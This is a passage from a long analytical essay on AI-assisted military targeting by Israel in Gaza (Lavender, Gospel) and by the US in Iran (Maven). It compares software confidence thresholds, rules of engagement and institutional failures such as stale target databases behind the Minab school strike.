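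The same investigation, published in November 2023, lists the number of targets Israel attacked in each of its major operations in Gaza. The daily averages can be calculated from these figures.

| Operation | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
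| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel first used Gospel in a 2021 operation, in which it struck fewer targets per day than in 2008–09 or 2012. A faster supply of targets did not by itself make the bombing faster. The daily rate jumped in 2023, when Israel's war aims and orders had changed as well as its software.

The supply of targets may have mattered more for how long the bombing could last. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. It did not run out in 2023. Earlier that year, the officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

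Halevi's answer to Netanyahu suggests that the army had fewer than 5,000 approved targets on the second day. If it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November, it must have found more than 10,000 others in about a month, or roughly 300 a day. Some of the attacks may have been repeat strikes or support for ground troops, which would lower the figure. But analysts who found 50 targets a year could not have come close to that rate, which is the best numerical evidence that the campaign depended on automation.

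The first days fit the view less well. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, calculates from the air force's announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours. That is roughly 860 a day, more than twice the average up to 10 November, and it came before the general approval of Lavender's lists. The army's spokesman gave a lower total of 2,687 for the first five days and classed 1,329 of those as "power targets", such as high-rises. So about half the targets in that count were selected under a policy about buildings, not because a resident had scored above a threshold.

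### The Israeli military's replies

The IDF has answered these charges several times. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints an early reply, and the IDF has since published a longer one. The table lists the main replies beside the charges.

| Charge | Reply | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants | It is "simply a database", and the military uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist | No |
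| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people for possible attack | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack | Yes, if analysts still had to confirm each name |
| After the sample check, officers no longer had to examine the evidence | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it | Not if the army dropped the rule; yes if units ignored it |
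| The army at times used a broader definition of a Hamas operative | Its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war | Only if the broader definition was not meant to decide who was a lawful target |
| The systems led to many more strikes and deaths | They make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error | Yes |

Most of the replies describe what the IDF's procedures "require" and "do not permit", which is not evidence of what analysts did in October 2023. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, uses this difference to reconcile the two accounts. He thinks the military is describing what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure, when an aid to analysis became a quick way to validate targets.

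He supports this by estimating that if perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, 36 targets an hour would have left about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments below the article that not every file needs a lawyer, that unnamed sources may be biased, and that the same facts would fit an army that used technology to obey the law. Elliott's explanation accounts for the disputes about practice but not for the denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist, because that denial is a claim about what the software does.

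The IDF said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that "these tools have minimized collateral damage". The tools could reduce the harm from each strike while total harm rises. In its first 35 days, the 2023 campaign hit about four times as many targets a day as the 2014 campaign, so harm per strike would have had to fall by roughly three-quarters to keep the daily toll the same. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by the NZ Herald, attributes the high death toll to the combination of faster targeting, doubtful accuracy and a greater tolerance for civilian deaths.

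Outsiders cannot settle the factual disputes. In its press release *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch wrote that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more witnesses. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The 24 may include some of the six officers, because Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation and the directors had already published some of the testimony as articles.

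In describing the film, the directors emphasize "orders, policies, and patterns of operation" rather than software, and they conclude that the mass killing of civilians was deliberate. One officer, asked why he had approved strikes on homes where he knew families were going about their lives, answered that "the objective is to destroy". If that was the objective, the identity of the suspected militant in each house mattered much less, and so did the confidence threshold used to select him.

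CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the military rejected the testimony soon after the premiere. The military issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that it denied letting AI select targets, ignoring the outcomes of strikes, or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports a further objection, that some of the witnesses were not in a position to know what they described, which is hard to check because they are anonymous.

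The film is about Gaza, so it cannot show whether Israel used similar settings in Lebanon or Iran. The American officials who described Maven's part in the 2026 campaign against Iran gave no thresholds or error rates, so there is little evidence from that campaign on who sets the threshold.

### Does the view reduce to a claim about orders?

One objection to this view is that people set the threshold. According to B., staff changed it because their superiors wanted more names, and a list of 37,000 people was useful only because the army had already decided to bomb junior militants in their homes. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 adds a moral argument, that shifting a "hyperparameter", an adjustable setting in a machine-learning program, absolves nobody. If staff change the threshold only to carry out an order, the view that settings drive the results looks like a claim about orders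 with some technical detail added.

Defenders of the view can reply that the same order has different effects depending on how many targets the staff can find. An order to kill every junior militant achieves little if nobody knows who they are. Pressing analysts who work by hand might produce a few more names a week, while pressing someone who controls a threshold can produce thousands within hours. The invented army in the previous section gained 12,240 names from one change. The system lets staff quickly meet a demand they would once have failed to meet, though with less reliable names.

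This reply shows that supply permits more strikes. Some critics make the stronger claim that supply creates the pressure to strike, but the testimony for that claim is weaker. B. described a shortage in which the demand for strikes came before the extra names. A source in the army's targets division gave better support for it, telling +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Staff judged this way have a reason to keep adding targets even if no commander has asked for them.

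The officer C. said that if one attack fell through, those planning the strikes moved straight on to the next, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". Having so many alternatives could protect civilians if superiors rewarded restraint, since an officer would lose little by dropping a strike that would kill a family. But the officers described superiors who wanted a fast pace.

A system may also change what people are willing to order. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The Prindle Institute (2024), an American ethics centre, argues that such ease separates people from the consequences of what they do and dulls their conscience. If so, officers approve strikes that they would have refused if they had built the case against each man themselves, and the system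 changes the results in a way that no order specifies. But the evidence is one officer's account of his own feelings. B. also called the atmosphere just after 7 October "painful and vindictive", and another officer, D., described hysteria in the professional ranks, a mood that would have existed without Lavender.

In Ben Daniel's legal version of this argument, a separate file for each target let officers see a mass bombardment as a series of lawful decisions. This matters only if the army would have held back without the files, and the testimony on that is mixed. A source who had worked on high-rise targets said that the army never hit one unless something in it could count as military, which suggests that officers did need a justification. But they could have found one without AI. A former intelligence official said that Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise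 into a target could find a way to do it.

Netanyahu's reply to Halevi raises the same doubt. When Halevi told him there were not enough approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. If the army would have obeyed without any target files, then without AI it might have destroyed as much with even less discrimination. But if it would have insisted on files, AI removed a real limit on the bombing. The share of the death toll that can be attributed to the systems depends on which is true, and nobody outside the army and the cabinet has the evidence to tell.

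The system's settings can still drive results independently of orders where the orders leave a setting open. A threshold that a commander knowingly sets is itself an order. But orders can establish that junior militants are targets without specifying what score makes someone a junior militant, or how many names to track at once. One officer told +972 and Local Call that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". This made sense to him at the time, but he later considered it a serious decision and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

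## The view that rules of engagement drive the results

Another group of critics believes that commanders' targeting decisions explain most of the deaths. Software can flag a man as a possible target, they argue, but orders determine whether he counts as one, how sure an officer must be, and how many of his neighbours a strike may kill. The officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative, for example, could do so only because his superiors had already decided to bomb junior militants in their homes.

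Several of them made this case in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, published the same month as the Lavender investigation. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said the choices about how to use it "are human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, said the problem was "what the AI lets militaries do". Merchant attributes more to the software, because his remark implies the same commanders would have done less without it.

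A 2019 American strike in Syria illustrates the argument and its weak point. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that the helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Whether the vehicle could be attacked depended on what the rules treated as a threat and on what the commander believed, but without Maven he might never have known it was there. Showing that orders drive the results therefore requires showing that different orders lead to different results with the same software, not just that a person gave the final order.

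### What the orders contain

American rules of engagement have several layers. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* traces them from a standing document, first issued in 1994 and last updated in 2005, through a classified appendix to each regional command's orders, to a soldier's pocket card. As many as nine lower levels of command may add detail in between. Lawyers, planners and weapons experts draft the rules, but a commander approves them. Policy and battlefield conditions can make them stricter or looser within the law.

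The most basic provision in rules of engagement lists the classes of target that forces may strike. An order may declare an entire armed group hostile or restrict attacks to its leaders. Another provision sets how certain the identification must be, either in words such as "near certainty" or as a required number of independent sources. The limit on civilian casualties can rise with the target's importance and the approving officer's rank.

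Delegation determines which officer decides how much risk to civilians is acceptable. In the campaign against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command made that decision at first. The coalition later delegated it to the task force commander or his deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. Delegation can matter even if the limit on risk stays the same, because a commander nearer the fighting can answer requests sooner and handle more of them.

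At the other extreme, American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, according to a leaked study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Any one of them could stop an operation. If each had independently refused one proposal in 20, together they would have stopped about 30% of proposals. Approval also takes time, during which the target may leave.

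### One candidate, several orders

Suppose a system gives a man a score of 88 out of 100 for membership in an armed group. Analysts also have a recorded call in which a friend teases him about falling asleep on guard duty. He is at home tonight, and the staff estimate that a strike there would kill nine civilians. Every morning he walks alone to a bakery.

Under permissive orders, any member of the group is a target, one source besides the score is enough, and a major may accept up to ten civilian deaths. The major approves the strike, and it is carried out that night.

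The man's score is 88 in each of these cases, but the rules change what happens next. If the orders permit attacks only on commanders and rocket crews, the analysts close the file. If the orders require a second independent source, the analysts keep looking, and may learn that he left the group last spring. If the major's limit is five, she has to ask a general or wait for the walk to the bakery. If her limit stays at ten but every strike on a home needs a general's signature, the strike isn't forbidden, but the man may have gone out by the time the general reads the file. A compulsory warning would let the neighbours leave, but it would also let the man leave.

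The same reasoning applies to a whole list. Suppose that 100 junior militants have all passed the confidence threshold and that the army strikes each one at home whenever the limit allows it. Twenty live alone. A strike would kill 4 civilians in each of 30 cases, 8 in each of 25, 16 in each of 15, and 30 in each of the last 10. (These figures are invented.)

| Limit per strike | Strikes allowed | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
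|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 120 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 75 | 320 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 90 | 560 | 6.2 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 adds 40 strikes, which kill 440 bystanders, an average of 11 per strike. A looser limit always adds the deadliest strikes, because the less deadly ones were already allowed.

The best argument for the view is that lowering the limit on expected bystander deaths can save more people than correcting the list of targets. Suppose that one name in ten is wrong and that the errors are spread evenly. With a limit of 20, perfect identification would spare nine wrongly chosen men and the 56 people expected to die around them. Lowering the limit to 5 would spare 440 bystanders, even if no names were corrected. The army would have to give up 40 strikes or wait until those men were away from other people.

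But the argument assumes that the list stays the same length, and a limit per strike does not cap total deaths if the list grows. If software makes the list ten times longer, with the same mix of homes, a limit of 5 allows 500 strikes and 1,200 expected deaths, more than twice the deaths expected from the short list with a limit of 20.

### Israel's orders of October 2023

The best-documented change of this kind happened in Israel. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had kept to the law. This evidence is therefore firmer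 than the evidence about Lavender's threshold, which the military has never confirmed.

Israeli procedure has four levels of risk, which allow up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths per strike. The highest level became the standard within hours of the Hamas-led attack.

| Date of order | What it allowed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters | Until 5 November for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
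| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes in Gaza together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day | Two days, after which there was no daily limit |
| 5 November | Risking more than 10 civilians to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat needed special permission | Tightened again by late January 2024 |
| By late January 2024 | Nearly all strikes this deadly needed special permission, except those on the most senior commanders | No end reported |

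In earlier wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. Even after January 2024, mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer.

The first order also extended the permitted targets to every fighter in Hamas and Islamic Jihad, lookouts, money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and tunnel entrances, many of them inside homes. It made optional the use of "roof knocks", small warning projectiles that give residents time to leave, and officers said they rarely used them in practice. Mid-ranking officers needed a senior commander's approval only for strikes near sensitive sites such as schools and clinics, and senior commanders regularly gave it. For a handful of Hamas leaders, senior generals or politicians could accept more than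 100 civilian deaths. A senior officer explained the changes by saying the leadership believed Israel's existence was in danger.

The daily limit of 500 endangered civilians was potentially the strictest of these rules. At the average pace of about 429 targets a day up to 10 November, it would have allowed little more than one per target. Officials called it a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that officers might have read it as a quota to fill. When the leadership removed the limit, it left the number of strikes to officers' judgement of what was lawful, just as the supply of targets was about to grow.

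The timing of the first order supports this view. Officers received it about two weeks before the army generally approved Lavender's lists. In the first days after the order, the air force largely struck targets that analysts had researched and vetted before the war, and 11 officers and officials said that it used up much of that target bank within days. The early strikes therefore came close to a test of the new orders on an existing target list. The test was imperfect because Gospel, in use since 2021, may have supplied some of those targets.

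Kingsley also describes one man whom Israel targeted under both sets of rules. Before the air force struck the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, in August 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and then dropped a warning projectile on the house. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a jet dropped a one-ton bomb, without warning, on a building where he was visiting relatives. It killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother.

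A confidence score cannot explain that difference, because Israel had known who al-Najjar was for at least nine years. But the strikes may have had different aims. The warning in 2014 gave the target a chance to escape along with his neighbours, so that strike may have been meant only to destroy the house, whereas the 2023 strike was evidently meant to kill him. The choice of aim was still an order rather than a software setting, although it was not a rule about civilian casualties.

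Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. This fits a limit of 20, but the air force was also making far more strikes than in earlier wars, which would have raised the number even under the old limit.

The later tightening of the rules is also hard to interpret, because the army was trying to save ammunition at the same time. It fired nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024.

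### Comparing the ratios

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. For the war that began in 2023, the newspaper reported, the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the ratio at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member and "exponentially higher" for more senior ones.

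The increase is more than fifteenfold, because the number of civilians rose while the target's rank fell. If the limit for a senior target in 2014 was one civilian, the limit for a junior target was presumably no higher.

The figures come from different people and do not fully agree. Mimran's is stricter than the pre-war practice that Kingsley describes, in which officers could sometimes risk five deaths. None of the four official levels is 15, so that figure may reflect a local rule or what soldiers saw their commanders approve. All of these numbers are upper limits, so a limit of 15 does not mean that 15 civilians died for each militant.

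A limit also does not guarantee that fewer than 15 people died, because officers compare it with a forecast. Early in the war, they often assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as the surrounding district, which they judged from phone use. On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a house in Zeitoun, a largely emptied part of Gaza City, while attacking what it described as a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and this method would have suggested that only a handful of people remained. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside, of whom at least 42 died. An officer could have approved that strike under a limit much lower than 20.

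Some units used a percentage instead of a number. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit's software showed a green light when it estimated that a building was no more than 25% occupied, and the building could then be passed to a commander for a decision. At that threshold, a house with 16 registered residents could hold up to four people, and a tower with 200 could hold up to 50. Unless the commander also checked the number of people, he could tell little from a green light about how many would die.

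### The American "near certainty" standard

The United States has used a much stricter rule for strikes on suspected terrorists outside active war zones. President Obama's 2013 policy, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. It also limited lethal force to people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and could not feasibly be captured. A footnote ruled out treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant. The policy's standard on civilian harm resembles the Israeli level that allows no civilian deaths.

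President Trump replaced the policy in 2017 with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. The new policy kept the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm non-combatants, but it let officials propose exceptions and set the level at which officers approved strikes. Groups engaged in "ongoing hostilities" against the United States became permitted targets even if they posed no imminent threat. According to the ACLU, which sued for the policy's release, it also loosened the standard for confirming that the target was present, though the government redacted the new wording.

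In 2022, President Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* returned the approval of named targets to the president. It required near certainty that a person belonged to a listed terrorist group and that no non-combatants would be harmed. An agency that could not meet these criteria, or that wanted to strike someone the president had not named, needed a formal exception.

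Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own policy, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. The following month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a directive that let commanders in Africa approve more strikes themselves and choose from a wider range of targets. An official told Air Force Times, in *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), that the change was partly a response to slow approvals, which military leaders said delayed strikes on targets that might soon move. Another official conceded to CBS News that the looser system raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. Al-Shabaab in Somalia was one of the groups discussed as a target.

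The protection for civilians has had nearly the same wording under three presidents, while the rules around it have changed repeatedly. A commander may still need near certainty that a strike will harm no non-combatants, but he can reach it more easily if the rules require less evidence that the target is present or is a combatant. If he mistakes a farmer for a fighter, he can be nearly certain that the strike will harm no non-combatants even though it will kill the farmer.

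"Near certainty" also has no published numerical value. If officers judged the odds correctly, about five strikes in every 100 would harm a non-combatant if it meant 95%, and about one if it meant 99%. Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* notes that the standard's practical meaning was an open question, since a strike in Somalia under it had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. A single casualty is compatible with either percentage, so it does not show which one the standard meant in practice.

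### "No stupid rules of engagement"

Hegseth has campaigned against strict rules of engagement for years. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he argued that demanding more certainty before soldiers opened fire had put his platoon in greater danger. He blamed military lawyers, although commanders issue the rules. As defence secretary, he told generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that he wanted "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters".

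On 2 March 2026, two days after that year's war with Iran began, Hegseth told reporters that the campaign would have "no stupid rules of engagement". Savage reports in *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*, for The New York Times, that on 4 March he described its rules as "designed to unleash American power, not shackle it". On 5 March he said that the authorities to engage were "maxed out". As evidence grew that an American missile had destroyed the school in Minab, he softened his tone and began to praise US forces' precautions to protect civilians.

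His argument is strongest for the situation he knew, a patrol that may come under fire while it waits to be sure. It is weaker for a missile strike on a building chosen in advance, where a further check usually takes time but does not expose a platoon to fire. Some commanders have also seen strict rules as militarily useful. A former civilian-protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes in Human Rights Watch's *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026) that senior officers came to regard civilian casualties as "operationally counterproductive", and that this led to tighter rules.

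The government has not published the rules it used in Iran. The near-certainty policy covers counterterrorism strikes, so it probably did not govern a war against the Iranian state. Hegseth did not say whether "maximum authorities" meant that junior officers approved more strikes, that more kinds of target were permitted, or that planners needed less certainty. In a longer copy of his article, carried by TribLive, Savage asks whether the Pentagon formally lowered its standards of certainty or whether Hegseth's language merely encouraged planners to move faster. In the second case, the written rules might have changed little.

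Admiral Cooper's memo of 26 May to his forces is of little help in establishing their rules of engagement. He told them to distinguish fighters from civilians in "Every target nomination. Every strike. Every engagement," according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. It restates law that already applied, and the published passages give no casualty limits or standards of proof.

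A rule requiring recent confirmation of each building's use could have prevented the Minab school strike, if someone had applied it. Iranian officials said the strike killed about 175 civilians, most of them children. The school had once been part of the naval base next door, and officials familiar with the preliminary findings said the strike relied on outdated intelligence. If the planners believed the building was still military, they may have expected few or no civilian deaths, so even a limit of zero might not have stopped them.

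### Did commanders choose how Lavender was used?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) support this view in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use advice from algorithms. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted, which they equate with Israel's established rules of engagement. Their source is The Washington Post's investigation.

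The Post's reporting supports part of this view. Analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours. Two people familiar with the work said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. This rule change could have had a large effect even if the scores stayed the same.

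Suppose that Lavender supplies 1,000 names, of which 700 are right, and that a check passes 90% of the right names and 20% of the wrong ones. One check leaves 630 right names and 60 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. A second, independent check leaves 567 and 12, or 98%. Dropping the second check therefore multiplies the wrong names by five. (These figures are invented too, and two checks that both relied on the same phone records would do less good.)

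The same article also contradicts the footnote. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said the only corroboration required at certain times was that the target was male. Officers had described the same check to +972 Magazine and said they spent about 20 seconds on it. A three-minute minimum for vetting cannot disprove the officers' account, because they were describing strikes for which nobody did that vetting.

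Kingsley's sources help reconcile the reports. At least eight officers said the amount of verification differed between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Kahn and her colleagues are right that reviews lasting seconds were not universal, but the evidence does not support dismissing them as a reporting error.

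Their claim about confidence levels has less support. The Post describes Lavender's percentage scores and the rules for corroborating them, but does not report which scores commanders accepted. The best evidence that superiors influenced the threshold is still B.'s account of attacking at a lower threshold when targets ran short, which comes from the investigation the footnote is meant to correct. The footnote also equates a confidence level with a rule of engagement. A commander can order a high standard of proof while a technician sets a low threshold, and the result then depends on whether anyone checks the system's output against the commander's standard.

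One of the Post's sources said that at the beginning of the war "they cut the work in half" on that checking, which the source thought acceptable in wartime. "The problem," the source said, "was that then they sometimes cut all the work." The first cut followed a change in the rules. If the military is right that its policy never allowed units to skip the checking entirely, the units that did so were breaking an existing rule, and a stricter one might not have changed whom they struck.

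## The view that institutional practice drives the results

People who blame institutional practice argue that a confidence score or a rule of engagement changes a strike only if somebody reviews the target properly, which takes current databases, trained analysts and time. Where an armed force lacks these, they expect a stricter rule or a better algorithm to achieve little. They point to cases where an army requires corroboration for every target but some units strike without any, as soldiers said some Israeli units did in Gaza.

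Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, makes a version of this argument in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says that, in his experience, civilian deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing tasks can make the same mistakes faster. He worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

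A check stops a mistaken strike only if someone reviews the target, the reviewer has evidence that the target is wrong, the reviewer recognises what the evidence means, and someone calls off the strike. The table gives invented probabilities for each step, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying across a row gives the share of mistaken strikes that the check stops.

| | Review takes place | Reviewer has the evidence | Reviewer recognises the mistake | Someone stops the strike | Mistakes caught |
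|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Better software for spotting mistakes | 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 72% |
| Staff skip half of the reviews | 45% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 33% |
| Evidence sits in a database few reviewers can search | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 7% |

Near-perfect recognition adds little in this example because mistakes are still missed at the other steps. When the evidence rarely reaches the reviewer, improving the other steps cannot raise the share of mistakes caught above 10%.

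### The strike on the Minab school

The main evidence for this view is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to pick up their children when the missiles hit.

Counts of the dead differ. According to the news agency AP, the monitoring group Airwars established the names of 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156. Iranian state media's figures are higher and less consistent. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted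 standard review of intelligence* (2026) cites them as 168 children and 14 adults, whereas AP gives 168 as the total. Airwars named 34 adults, so the figure of 14 is probably wrong.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of potential targets, in which each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that the school building had once been part of the naval base and that the DIA's data still labelled it a military target when Central Command's officers used them to produce coordinates for the strike.

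The site had changed by then. Between 2013 and 2016, Iranian workers fenced the building off from the base, took down nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to Just Security, and appeared in Iranian business listings.

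These signs would have been less obvious to a reviewer with thousands of entries to confirm and a file that called this one a naval facility than they are to someone who already knows the building was a school. But under the procedure, intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. As of March, investigators had not established why nobody did.

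In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at Minab in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official confirmed the main point to AP, saying that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier but target developers did not know of it.

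In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the department had ignored the analyst's concerns, and wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If the press accounts are right, the people who revalidated the target had not ignored the analyst's note, because they had never seen it. Their reviews added little protection, however many there were, because each one started from the same file. A warning that someone had read and dismissed would need a different remedy.

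The fault extended beyond this one note. The Decoder says that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

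There were also too few people to keep the files current. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. The DIA also had to choose what to watch, and it gave Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

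**Fewer people were looking for civilians.** In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian harm, which grew to about 200 staff. Former personnel told ProPublica that the Trump administration eliminated around 90% of it (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026). Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. These specialists would have spent the months before a war mapping where civilians lived, worked and studied, and updating the no-strike list. According to a Bloomberg investigation reported by EconoTimes, none of them assessed the Minab site before the strike.

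A rough calculation shows how much such a cut could matter. If checking one site for civilian use takes an hour (an invented figure) and a specialist works eight hours a day, ten people can cover 1,000 sites in 12 or 13 working days, while one person needs 125. It is harder to say whether the full team would have reached this particular school. It would have had a good chance, given how much public information there was. But Wes Bryant, who joined the programme in 2024, told AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there, so the programme had not fixed it before the cuts. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and has since become a prominent critic of the administration. The programme's opponents had argued that the law of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders slower to adapt their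 operations.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March the total was 5,500, an average of about 460 a day over 12 days. That was less than half the first day's count but slightly above Israel's average of 429 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the war. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff who maintained the files, and three others said that older targets may not have been vetted again.

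The pace can explain why the last checks failed, but not why the label was wrong. The base at Minab was a fixed site of the kind that planners choose well in advance, and nearly seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, most of them without any urgency. The delay suggests that the problem lay in the databases and the shortage of staff, and changing the pace in February 2026 would not have fixed either.

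Two features of the final review made a late discovery less likely. American reviewers normally check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they request a computerised comparison of old and new satellite images only if they notice something odd. A reviewer therefore had to suspect a change before using the tool best suited to finding one. Vetting by the wider intelligence community is also optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

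**Reliance on Maven.** Bloomberg's sources said the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day. They also said software had cut work on the proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a summary of Bloomberg's report in a partisan newsletter, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not.

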